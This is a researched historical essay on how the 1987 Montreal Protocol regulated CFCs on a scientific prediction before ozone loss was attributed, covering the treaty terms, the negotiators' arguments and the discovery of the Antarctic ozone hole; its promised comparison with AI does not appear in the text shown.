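# The Montreal Protocol: Regulating Ozone Loss on a Scientific Prediction, and the Comparison with AI

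## The ozone layer, CFCs and the two treaties

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty of 16 September 1987 under which states limit the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. It is a protocol to a looser treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted on 22 March 1985. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Negotiators worried most about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable industrial compounds that manufacturers put into spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. The Protocol also covers halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers.

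Chemists predicted in 1974 that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had not firmly established a loss over populated regions. They had found a severe loss over Antarctica but had not yet settled its cause.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two. It forms when ultraviolet sunlight splits ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which can then join other oxygen molecules. About nine-tenths of the atmosphere's ozone is in the stratosphere. The ozone layer is the region of the stratosphere where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and it is densest at about 25 km. Of the ultraviolet bands, UV-B matters most, and it damages DNA. When column ozone (the total amount of ozone above a point on the ground) falls, more UV-B reaches people,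 crops and animals.

CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, which is much of why they appealed to industry. In 1972 factories made about 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 0.5 million tonnes of CFC-12, the two main kinds, and American output of fluorocarbons had been growing by nearly 9% a year. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where this gas would end up. Their hypothesis, published in June 1974, has five steps.

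1. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. Hydroxyl (OH), which removes many other gases from the air, does not break them down, and sunlight near the ground lacks the short wavelengths that they absorb.
2. Slow mixing carries them up into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland put their lifetime in the atmosphere at 40 to 150 years.
3. At 20 to 40 km, ultraviolet light of roughly 175 to 220 nanometres reaches the molecules and splits off a chlorine atom.
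4. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
5. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine is now free to repeat step 4.

Step 3 is ordinary chemistry, since almost every molecule of several atoms will decompose under ultraviolet light of short enough wavelength, as Rowland (2018) notes in his Nobel lecture. At lower altitudes, the oxygen and ozone overhead filter out that light. Steps 4 and 5 together turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules (O₃ + O → 2 O₂). The chlorine is a catalyst and comes out unchanged, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone, about 10,000 molecules for each chlorine atom according to a lecture slide from Columbia University. The cycle pauses when chlorine takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride. Hydroxyl can release the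 chlorine again, and it leaves permanently only by drifting back down to the lower atmosphere.

To judge how much ozone CFCs could destroy, Molina and Rowland compared chlorine with nitrogen oxides, which scientists already believed regulated natural ozone. If production stayed at the 1972 rate, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above each square centimetre of the Earth. Nitric oxide molecules enter the stratosphere naturally at about the same rate. Other researchers had estimated that a similar quantity of nitric oxide from high-flying aircraft would remove 6% of column ozone. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with free oxygen six times as fast as nitrogen dioxide does.

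If the hypothesis was right, waiting for proof was risky. CFCs take years to rise to the stratosphere, so any ozone loss that instruments detected would probably keep growing for some time even if emissions fell, and recovery could take as long as the molecules last. The calculation also had a large gap. It covered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

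### From the hypothesis to the treaties

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis |
| September 1976 | The US National Academy of Sciences supports it but advises postponing regulation |
| 17 March 1978 | Three US agencies order an end to CFCs in most spray cans |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
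| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| October 1987 | An Antarctic expedition ends; its findings point to chlorine as the main cause of the hole |
| March 1988 | The United States votes to ratify; the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review, reports ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere |

Accounts differ on the date of the American spray-can ban because it came in stages. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out in October 1976, a month after the Academy's report. In 1977 those two agencies and the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a three-step timetable. The best single date for the ban is 17 March 1978, when it was legally adopted, according to a later rule by EPA (1993). Manufacturers had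 to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978 and stop filling cans with them on 15 December. Shipment of remaining stocks between states ended on 15 April 1979, under the schedule in EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

Sprays made up over half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s. According to the 1993 rule, the ban cut the national total by nearly half, but some of that drop came before the ban. EPA reported in a 1978 press release that spray emissions fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, as firms switched to other propellants or to pumps. The ban did not cover refrigeration, foams or solvents.

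### What the Vienna Convention required

Thirty-six states took part in the Vienna conference of March 1985. The signature table in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists 20 of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, as signing on the closing day. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, negotiated as a bloc and signed the same day. Britain signed in May, and Austria, the host, did not sign until September. Japan never signed the convention but joined it in 1988.

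They signed a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols. The parties agreed to cooperate in research and monitoring, exchange technical and commercial information, report on what they had done, and meet regularly. They also promised to take “appropriate measures” against harm from activities that alter the ozone layer. But the duty to control such activities applied only “should it be found” that they had, or were likely to have, adverse effects. The convention set no limit or deadline for any chemical. An annex lists substances that might affect ozone, in no order of priority, including CFCs, carbon dioxide, methane and water vapour.

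Negotiators had also been drafting a protocol on CFCs but had failed to finish it. The conference therefore passed a separate resolution, printed in the final act, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published as *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). In the resolution, delegates recognised both “the possibility” that CFCs could significantly deplete ozone and the need to assess the matter further. They asked UNEP to resume the talks and to call a conference, if possible in 1987, to adopt a protocol. They also urged all states to control their CFC emissions as far as practicable in the meantime, but this request was not binding.

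### What the Montreal Protocol required

UNEP held the conference on schedule, from 14 to 16 September 1987, and its *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists 55 states and the EC as participants. Sources differ on how many signed on the last day. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) gives the United States and 22 others. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists 24 states and the EC, and is the better authority because its signature table dates each signature separately. The Soviet Union signed in December. When signing closed a year after the conference, the total had reached 46, including the EC. China attended the conference but did not sign, and India sent only observers.

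Unlike the Convention, the Protocol set numerical limits. They covered five CFCs and three halons, and were calculated from each country's production and consumption in 1986.

| From | Chemicals | Ceiling on annual consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | CFCs | 100% of the 1986 level |
| 1 January 1992 | Halons | 100% of the 1986 level |
| 1 July 1993 | CFCs | 80% of the 1986 level |
| 1 July 1998 | CFCs | 50% of the 1986 level |

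The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It assigns each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which measures its destructive power relative to CFC-11. A country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by this figure, then adds up the results. A tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes, and a tonne of halon-1301 counts as 10. The ceiling applies to the total for the group, so a country could cut one CFC sharply and keep using another.

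Production had the same ceilings, but a producing country could exceed them by 10% of its 1986 output, or 15% in the last stage, to supply developing countries or to take over output from another party's plants. A country that made 100 weighted tonnes in 1986 could still make 65 after July 1998. The halving would take effect unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, also representing two-thirds of their combined consumption, voted to cancel it.

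Developing countries could delay each step by ten years as long as their consumption stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. The other parties promised to help them obtain substitutes and to arrange aid, but the text doesn't specify an amount or create a fund. Within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, every party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states that had not joined.

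The Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it, those states accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, and the Vienna Convention was in force. The consumption threshold meant that a group of small countries could not bring the treaty into force without the large users. The Convention needed twenty ratifications and came into force only on 22 September 1988, a year after delegates had signed the Protocol. The EC and Britain deposited their ratifications of the Protocol on 16 December 1988, and it took effect on schedule.

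From 1990, the parties had to reassess the controls at least every four years in light of new science and technology. They could tighten the limits by a vote that bound all parties, and they later did so.

### Prediction, observation and attribution

"The science" in this case meant at least three different things, and a government might have had any one of them to consider without the others.

Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss from laboratory measurements and a simple model of the atmosphere, without any record of missing ozone. The loss remained a prediction for a long time. Robert Watson, who chaired the Ozone Trends Panel's review, still wrote in the *Introduction* to its report, which followed the Protocol, that scientists had “postulated” such losses for more than a decade.

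The first striking observation of ozone loss came in May 1985, when *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported the collapse of spring ozone over the British station at Halley Bay. By 1984 the ozone layer there was only about two-thirds as thick in spring as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, an account from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, described a smooth decline from about 1975 that appeared in no other season. Theory had hardly led anyone to expect this loss. Models of the atmosphere at 30° north had suggested that total ozone would change little for at least another decade, and Farman and colleagues complained that people often took those results as estimates for the whole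 globe.

The discovery of the hole did not show that CFCs had destroyed the missing ozone. A scientific review hosted by NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, considers several possible causes: changes in the movement of air, nitrogen oxides produced by solar activity, and other chemical theories. The expedition that decided between them ended in October 1987, according to NJIT, so it was still under way when delegates signed the Protocol in Montreal. A chronology from WMO, the World Meteorological Organization, also places the proof after the Protocol. The scientists met to present their full results the following May, and Physics Today's *Ozone depletion at the poles* reported that the data left “no doubt” that CFCs were primarily responsible. Ice clouds in the cold polar stratosphere seemed to help free the chlorine, through the kind of surface reaction that the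 1974 calculation had left out.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they had a prediction of ozone loss for the whole globe and an observation of it over Antarctica, but no accepted attribution to a cause in either case. The Ozone Trends Panel did not report a loss over the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the negotiating governments' citizens lived, until March 1988, when it put the loss at 1.7 to 3%. Attribution therefore cannot explain why governments signed, but it may have affected ratification, since the United States deposited its ratification in April 1988 and the EC in December.

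Precaution means acting against a possible serious harm before anyone has established that it exists or what causes it. In the Protocol's preamble, the parties are “determined to protect the ozone layer by taking precautionary measures”, with elimination of the chemicals as the ultimate aim. Progress toward that aim was to depend on scientific knowledge and on technical and economic considerations, so the precautions would be taken in stages. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, delegates had recognised a “possibility” of significant depletion with “potentially” adverse effects. In 1987 they used firmer wording, writing that emissions “can” significantly deplete the layer and that adverse effects were “likely”.

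A preamble records the wording delegations could agree on, so it is weak evidence of why each of them signed. Some historians and participants hold that the prediction of ozone loss was enough to make states act. Others credit the discovery of the ozone hole, whether or not its cause had been established. A third view is that the science mattered less than the interests of the leading states and their chemical firms. A fourth is that governments could accept a modest treaty on unsettled evidence because they could revise it later. The dispute is over whether the prediction, the observation of the hole or its attribution to CFCs moved states to act, if any of them did.

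## The view that states acted on a prediction

Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP, opened the Vienna conference on 18 March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole. In his speech, *Facing a Distant Threat*, Tolba (1985) told the delegates that depletion of the ozone layer was “not yet upon us”. He said governments had agreed earlier treaties, on endangered species and regional seas, only after the damage was plain, but this time they could act first. He admitted that nobody had recorded a statistically significant loss of total ozone, and that scientists' understanding had changed from one negotiating session to the next. But he thought CFCs should be cut because nobody knew how the atmosphere would respond to continued production, and once the loss had arrived it might be too late to prevent worse.

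Two other participants, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and Daniel Albritton, an atmospheric scientist at NOAA, gave fuller versions of Tolba's view after the Protocol was signed, with hindsight that he did not have. Albritton described the advice that scientists had given to the delegations.

### What the scientists advised

Scientists presented three possible futures for CFC emissions: continued growth of several per cent a year, growth at half that rate, or a freeze at the current level. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, Albritton reports that models predicted an average loss of about 10% of the world's column ozone in less than 75 years if emissions grew by 3% a year. If governments froze emissions in the near future, the predicted average loss was only 1–2% over 75 years.

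On those figures a freeze looks sufficient. But the average hid large differences by latitude and altitude.

| Part of the ozone layer | Predicted change within 75 years, under a freeze |
|---|---|
| Whole column, global average | 1–2% loss |
| Whole column, equator | less than 1% loss |
| Whole column, 40° N | 4% loss |
| Whole column, 60° N | up to 7% loss |
| Upper stratosphere | up to 25% loss |
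| Below 30 km | 10% gain |

New York and Madrid lie near 40° N, and Oslo, Stockholm and Leningrad near 60° N. Albritton thought the latitude figures were perhaps the most telling part of the advice, because the losses in the north were well outside the natural variation of column ozone. Tolba had told the Vienna conference that a 1% loss of ozone lets through about 2% more UV-B. At that ratio, a 7% loss would mean about 14% more UV-B at Oslo's latitude.

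The changes in ozone at different altitudes mattered for climate. Losing a quarter of the ozone in the upper stratosphere would cool that region by about 5°C and might alter air circulation there. The extra ozone lower down would warm the surface because ozone at that height acts as a greenhouse gas.

Albritton summarises what theory could justify in September 1987. If governments did nothing, substantial ozone losses were likely, especially at high latitudes. If they froze emissions, the average loss would probably stay acceptable, provided that carbon dioxide and methane kept rising as expected, since both gases partly offset the effect of chlorine. To keep the changes at each latitude and altitude acceptable as well, they would need a “substantial reduction” in emissions, which Albritton's summary does not quantify. Changes counted as acceptable if losses at high latitudes and altitudes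 were no larger than natural variation and the added surface warming was less than a quarter of that expected from carbon dioxide.

### Why growth made so much difference

Emissions that grow by 3% a year double about every 23 years and multiply by about 9.2 over 75 years (1.03⁷⁵). At half that growth rate, they would multiply by only about three over the same period.

CFCs accumulate, so total emissions matter more than emissions in the final year. Over 75 years, emissions would total 75 times the starting annual amount under a freeze and about 273 times that amount with 3% growth, or 3.6 times as much. The predicted ozone loss increased by a larger factor, from 1–2% under a freeze to about 10% with 3% growth, probably because carbon dioxide and methane offset a larger share of a small loss than of a large one.

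The most alarming figure depended on an economic forecast as well as on chemistry, so the delegations had reason to argue about both. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the record of negotiations in Geneva that April, describes a dispute over the forecast. A US EPA official thought the scenarios probably understated future growth in halons and in developing countries. Representatives of the European CFC industry questioned the projected growth rates and the share of production that developing countries were using.

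Governments could at least see that CFC output was growing again. CFC emissions had levelled off after 1974, and the problem seemed for a while to be resolving itself. Then output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by about 7% in 1983, according to an industry report that Tolba cited in Vienna. Albritton says the renewed growth was one of the main reasons interest in regulation revived, and that the 10% projection was a very strong motive for convening the Montreal talks. If he is right, the prediction persuaded governments partly because they could observe one of its inputs, CFC sales.

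Because CFCs last so long, Albritton adds, a limited cut now would do more in the long run than a drastic cut later.

### Doubtful measurements and agreeing models

Scientists also showed the negotiators measurements indicating that ozone was falling. The worldwide network of ground instruments recorded a fall of about 4% in total ozone in the 1980s, after a flat decade. A second ground-based method, which estimates ozone at different heights, showed a fall of about 7.5% above 30 km, roughly what the theory predicted. A satellite launched in 1978 showed a loss of about 13% at high latitudes above 30 km, more than the theory predicted.

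According to Albritton, one group at Montreal thought these results broadly supported the theory. Another group objected that dust from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón could distort the height estimates, that the satellite's sensors drifted, and that six or seven years was too short to establish a trend. He concludes that the observations “were not considered entirely believable”, whereas theory could justify strong predictions. This is unusual, because one would expect measurements to carry more weight than models.

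The models were influential partly because their results had converged. Tolba told the Geneva meeting that American and European delegates had left the previous round, in February 1987, with quite different predictions. UNEP then brought leading modellers together at Würzburg in West Germany on 9 and 10 April. Each ran the same nine scenarios, and the results mostly differed by less than the margin of error in each model. The modellers predicted that a true global freeze would keep ozone loss below 2% by 2050. Tolba concluded that governments could no longer cite scientific disagreement as a reason to oppose controls. But Japan's delegate complained that nobody had invited Japan to Würzburg and said that its expert would have to examine the report.

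Once the models agreed, a delegation that wanted to do nothing could no longer justify delay by picking the model that suited it. The models could still have been wrong, since they could share the same omissions, and the predictions had already changed several times since 1974.

### Benedick's argument

*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick's (2005) testimony to a US Senate committee, gives the fullest argument that governments acted on theory. The argument has five premises.

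1. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the mid-latitudes. At existing emission levels, the models did not even predict global depletion for at least another twenty years.
2. Nobody had evidence of an increase in UV-B at the Earth's surface. Such measurements as existed showed a decrease.
3. Most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly. It did not fit the models, and it might have had natural causes.
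4. Controls would impose substantial costs in the short term, while the benefits lay in the future.
5. Governments signed a strong treaty all the same.

He concludes that the Protocol was not a response to harmful events but “preventive action on a global scale”.

The premises describe mostly accurately what scientists had established. Talbot, in the law review comment *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, agrees that scientists confirmed the causal link only after the signing. But the first premise understates the evidence, because delegates had seen measurements that suggested a decline, even if half of those present distrusted them.

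The third premise is about what scientists thought, and delegates may have reacted differently. Albritton claims that nobody put the hole or the unfinished review of ozone trends “on the table as a rationale”, because scientists had not reached a consensus on either. But UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) shows that UNEP's deputy head opened the talks that December by mentioning both the hole and reported ozone losses over northern Europe. Argentina's delegate worried about depletion near the tip of South America, and Norway's said there was scientific evidence of general depletion. Albritton may have meant only the formal scientific advice, but the delegates were still thinking about the hole.

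Even if all the premises are true, they show only that governments did not wait for proof. To conclude that the prediction moved them, Benedick must also assume that nothing else could have outweighed the costs. But an unexplained ozone hole can frighten people as much as an explained one, perhaps more. The costs may also have looked bearable to the governments that pushed hardest for controls. Benedick himself says that an American coalition of about 500 producers and users of CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began.

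His accounts also differ in emphasis. In a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, Benedick called the science of 1987 “speculative”, then said it had been “strikingly clear for the negotiators” that the probable consequences of depletion were global, fatal and only decades away. The two statements are compatible if delegates doubted whether depletion would happen but not how bad it would be. Still, “fatal” is hard to reconcile with Albritton's figures, which put the average loss at about 10% after most of a century of unchecked growth.

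### The conditions attached to precaution

The Protocol's preamble partly supports Benedick. In UNEP's *Preamble*, the parties promise “precautionary measures” in the same clause that sets conditions on eliminating the chemicals, and they attach similar conditions to protective measures in general. Governments could therefore begin before they had proof, but how far they went would depend on later findings, whether substitutes worked and what they cost.

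Negotiators settled this balance late. The preamble to UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), which lawyers prepared in The Hague that July, still recognises only “the possibility” that CFCs can significantly deplete ozone. It provides for precautionary measures but leaves elimination to an article on future votes, and it mentions scientific and technical considerations but not economic ones. By September the delegates had taken a firmer position on the danger, deleting “the possibility” and moving elimination into the preamble, but they had also become more careful about cost, adding economic considerations in two places.

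The parties later amended the protocol's preamble to refer to the “scientifically established problem of ozone depletion”, a claim they had not made in the original 1987 text. The amended preamble appears in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) on PacLII, an online treaty collection.

### Was the 50% cut precautionary?

The scientists had advised a substantial reduction, and governments agreed to halve consumption. The records of the talks show how they reached that number.

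| Date | Source of proposal | Limits on CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | United States | A freeze, then staged cuts of perhaps 95% |
| December 1986 | European Community | A production limit, possibly at the 1986 level |
| April 1987 | Tolba | A freeze in 1990, then cuts to zero by 2000 |
| April 1987 | Switzerland | An immediate freeze, then a 50% cut within five years |
| April 1987 | European Community | A freeze, then a 20% cut |
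| April 1987 | Draft after the Geneva talks | A freeze, a 20% cut, then possibly a further 30% |
| July 1987 | Draft for Montreal | A freeze, a 20% cut, then a 50% cut from the 1986 level |

The 50% cut was a compromise, less than the Americans and Tolba wanted and more than the EC had offered. Tolba put the figures in the July draft after informal consultations in Brussels. The EC defended its 20% as the strictest limit that the largest possible number of countries would accept, which is a judgement about diplomacy rather than ozone. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that American experts thought the provisional deal did not go far enough.

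The compromise may not have met the scientists' own standard. Albritton notes that the 20% cut might achieve only an approximate global freeze, because some countries would probably stay outside the treaty. When he presented his account, an audience member suggested that the world might not achieve a true freeze until the parties had completed every step, including the halving. In that case, the treaty as signed would have allowed ozone losses of about 4% at 40° N and up to 7% at 60° N, which the scientists had warned might be unacceptable. Albritton nevertheless reports that most of the scientists who advised the negotiators thought the Protocol matched the evidence well.

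A compromise can still be precautionary. If an early cut is worth more than a deeper one later, a government that fears ozone loss has good reason to sign a moderate treaty now. The negotiators also disagreed about what should happen if the science stayed uncertain. Under Tolba's plan, cuts would continue to zero, with scientific reviews every four years to check whether they were still necessary. The EC wanted to stop after a 20% cut and go further only if a review justified it. The Protocol combined the two approaches. Cuts up to 50% would take effect unless a large majority voted to cancel them, as in Tolba's plan, while any further reduction needed a new decision, as the EC wanted. Governments therefore agreed to cut the first half of their consumption as a precaution, but wanted more evidence before cutting the rest.

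### Did the prediction move them?

Benedick had reasons to present the treaty as an act of foresight. He had led the American delegation and defended its position against opponents in Washington, and in 2001 and 2005 he was drawing lessons for climate policy. Others have gone further. Morris, in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, written for an environmental institute, calls the treaty the first complete application of precaution to the global environment because countries have phased out over 98% of ozone-depleting substances. That figure shows the treaty's eventual success but is poor evidence of why governments signed it in 1987, since they agreed on a complete phase-out only after scientists had tied CFCs to the damage.

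Joe Farman, who led the team that discovered the ozone hole, gave the world less credit for foresight. After ministers accepted in 1989 that a complete phase-out was needed, he wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem seemed in sight “by good fortune rather than good judgement”. He was describing how the danger had nearly gone unnoticed, so his remark is compatible with some delegates having judged well in 1987.

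The best evidence for Benedick's view comes from statements officials made at the time. In 1977 the US Congress authorised EPA to regulate any substance that “may reasonably be anticipated” to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so American regulators did not need proof. In April 1987 the delegate from West Germany, an EC member, conceded that nobody had strictly proved that CFC emissions harmed health. He argued that precautionary action was urgent because effective countermeasures would in all probability be impossible by the time anyone proved it. However, he also believed that scientists had gathered enough proof that CFCs were modifying the ozone layer, so he was not relying on a hypothesis alone.

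Delegates drew different conclusions from scientific uncertainty. In December 1986, Japan's delegate called for measures to prevent damage before it was too late. Four months later, he said governments should consider factors including scientific uncertainty, economic impact and the lack of substitutes before setting limits, and warned that many countries could not support strict ones.

The United States had already acted on the prediction alone when it adopted its ban on most CFC sprays in 1978, before scientists had discovered the ozone hole. But sprays were easier to give up than other uses of CFCs. Tolba remarked in Vienna that the first reductions had been bearable because many of the uses were frivolous compared with the risk. The ban therefore shows that a prediction can be enough to prompt action when the sacrifice is small, but leaves open whether it could have led to a treaty that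 also covered refrigeration, foams and solvents.

The Vienna conference poses a problem for this view. Tolba argued plainly for acting on a prediction, but the delegates did not agree to any limits. Two and a half years later, they agreed to halve consumption. Defenders of the view can answer that the prediction was better supported by then. CFC production was rising again, and the Würzburg comparison had settled the disagreement between models. In 1986 the WMO and NASA had also published a three-volume assessment by an international group of scientists, which Albritton calls the real foundation of the scientific case at Montreal. But the world had also learned of the ozone hole in that interval, so the timing alone cannot show how much the stronger prediction and the hole each contributed to the agreement.

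## The view that the Antarctic ozone hole produced the agreement

Because the ozone hole became known between the Vienna conference and the Montreal Protocol, many people have concluded that it produced the treaty. UKRI states that the discovery “led directly” to the Protocol. In *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a Georgetown University teaching case, Goodman and Bogart write that the discovery prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with American industry and other governments.

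### The discovery at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since 1956 with a Dobson spectrophotometer. This instrument compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one it absorbs weakly, and the ratio shows how much ozone lies overhead. Scientists give the result in Dobson units, where 100 units of ozone would make a layer 1 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure.

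Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 and took over a backlog of ozone readings that earlier staff had written on paper. The Survey was planning an open day, and people were worried that Concorde's exhaust or spray cans might damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely. He compared that year's readings with older ones, expecting to show visitors that nothing had changed, but found that ozone levels had dropped. He kept working through the backlog, and his plot of the lowest spring values convinced Joe Farman, his head of department, that something was happening over Antarctica.

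In October 1983, ozone over Halley fell below 200 units for the first time. The decline continued after the treaty, and October values there were 120 to 150 units in the 1990s, less than half those of the 1960s, according to *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014).

The full records reached Cambridge by ship, usually more than a year after the observations, which helps explain why the team did not publish until 1985. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites had also measured the low values, and whether the eruption of El Chichón might be responsible. The letter went to a centre that flew balloons and did not manage the satellite instruments. Shanklin says he also wrote to NASA's satellite group and that "fortunately" nobody replied.

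Shigeru Chubachi had also found unusually little ozone over Japan's Syowa station in 1982. He presented the result at a conference in Greece in 1984, but few people noticed.

### Did NASA's software throw the hole away?

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been mapping ozone since 1978, so people asked why the agency had not found the hole first. The usual answer is that its computers had discarded the evidence. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says that NASA programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when it went back to the full record.

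Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, called this a "myth" in a letter printed in The IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He traced it to a colleague's wrong answer on the American television programme Nova. Bhartia, a member of the same team, and McPeters gave a fuller account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018).

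The software converted satellite readings into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. Nobody had reliably measured less than 180 units before 1983, so the software flagged lower readings as suspect but did not delete them.

Processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not reach the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. They quickly noticed a jump in the number of flags. They first suspected that the instrument had failed, so they checked it against ground readings from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ones they had. Staff there had reported 300 units where the satellite gave less than 180. The South Pole figures were wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths, but NASA did not know this. New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December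 the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague in August 1985, but Farman and colleagues published in May, before the conference took place.

The usual story is therefore about half right. The software set the low values aside, and Bhartia and McPeters acknowledge a “large rejection of data over Antarctica”. But people at NASA saw the flags and investigated them almost a year before the British paper. Farman never fully accepted this. In an oral history excerpted on RealClimate, a climate science blog, he said NASA had been flagging about 70% of its October data while nobody looked, and the agency knew of the loss by about January 1985. The title of the December 1984 abstract already refers to “anomalously small ozone densities” over the South Pole, which counts against his account.

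A 2015 analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by UKRI, estimated that the Protocol would have come five to ten years later if the British team of Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin had not found the hole when they did. That is hard to believe, because NASA was due to present its own results in Prague three months after the British paper appeared. Gavin Schmidt, the NASA climate scientist who wrote the RealClimate post, also thinks that another group would soon have reported the hole, with similar effects on the negotiations. Deloitte's estimate would be more plausible if nobody had found the hole for years.

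### How the hole could have moved governments

NASA's scientists showed a map of ozone over Antarctica, as measured on 1 October 1983, at a meeting in Prague. Sherwood Rowland saw the map at another meeting that month, borrowed a copy and passed it to the New York Times, which printed it on 7 November 1985. British scientists had published a graph of readings from one station, but the map showed ozone loss over an area the size of a continent. The newspaper called this area a hole, although some ozone always remained inside it.

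The discovery also gave people reason to fear large ozone losses that nobody had predicted. Scientists had expected CFCs to reduce column ozone by about 1% per decade, with the first signs near 40 km. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences had suggested a global loss of 5–9% in a hundred years. But October ozone over Halley had fallen by about 30% in little more than a decade, and the loss was at a height where nobody had predicted any sensitivity to chlorine. Even someone who doubted that CFCs were responsible could conclude that the ozone layer was less stable than the models implied, and that the next unexpected loss might occur over a populated region.

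Shanklin thinks the image mattered most. In 2010 he wrote in Nature that the hole “sounded threatening”, that people linked thinner ozone with cancer, and that nobody was asking the public to change its way of life radically (quoted in Moseman, *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action—and Why Climate Change Hasn't*). The last reason has little to do with the hole, because it would have made CFC controls easier to accept whether people were responding to a picture or to a forecast.

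Negotiators also remembered the hole as important. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official, negotiated the Protocol's article on controls. In an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections, he called the hole's discovery “one of the big events affecting the negotiations”. But he doesn't describe a delegation changing its position because of the hole. Most of his account is about how to define emissions, what to do about trade with countries outside the treaty, and how to treat developing countries.

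The political scientist Karen Litfin suggests how the hole could have influenced delegates even though they had agreed not to discuss it. In *Ozone discourses* (1994), she argues that scientific findings do not determine policy by themselves, because governments work out their interests partly from how others present the evidence. She calls the people who carry findings from researchers to officials "knowledge brokers". In her account, the hole helped create a sense of crisis that made delegates more willing to listen to arguments for precaution.

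Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who organised the international assessment of 1986, is the obvious candidate for such a broker. He brought the satellite maps to London to show Farman at the American embassy, and he included several of them, in colour, in the assessment. One delegate recalled that Watson showed pictures of the hole as the Montreal talks began. The delegate compared the negotiators to a jury told to disregard testimony it has already heard. Watson later told the sociologist Reiner Grundmann that the hole's size and its return every year had impressed the delegates, especially those from the EC.

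This is good evidence that delegates saw the pictures, but weaker evidence that the pictures changed anyone's vote. Watson was judging the effect of his own presentations, and everyone spoke after scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole, when it was easy to remember having been alarmed.

### Three explanations and three expeditions

Albritton left the hole out of the scientific advice because researchers disagreed about its cause. Farman and colleagues had suggested that chlorine was destroying the ozone, helped by the extreme cold of the Antarctic spring. Other scientists thought that a change in air movements was lifting ozone-poor air from the lower atmosphere into the stratosphere. A third group blamed the solar cycle, because an active sun produces nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere that could sink over the pole and destroy ozone there. If the cause was air movement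 or the sun, cutting CFCs would not close the hole.

The Halley records were evidence against both natural explanations. Farman's team had also measured winds and temperatures and found no shift during the five years of dramatic loss, though he recalled that people kept telling him “it's all transport”. Shanklin pointed out that the British series covered more than one of the sun's roughly 11-year activity cycles, which should have ruled out a solar cause immediately. The satellite scientists were using only their own, shorter record.

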